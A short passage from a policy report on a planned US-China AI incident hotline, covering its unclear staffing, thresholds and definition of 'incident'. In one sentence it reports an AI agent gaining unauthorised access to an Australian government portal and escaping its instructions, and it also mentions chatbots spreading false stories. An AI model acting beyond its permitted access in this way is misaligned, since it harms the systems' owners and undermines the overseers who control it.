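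The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. But in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the governments would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

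They have not defined "incident" either. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. American officials might see no reason to call Beijing about this, since it didn't involve China's networks or citizens, but Chinese officials might want to know that such agents can escape their instructions. Beijing could also regard an American chatbot that spreads false stories about China as an incident, since Chinese rules treat such content as a security problem. The channel can still work without a definition, as the UN's directory of cyber contacts does, because the government making the call decides what to report. It would be less reliable for an accident that the government responsible would rather hide.
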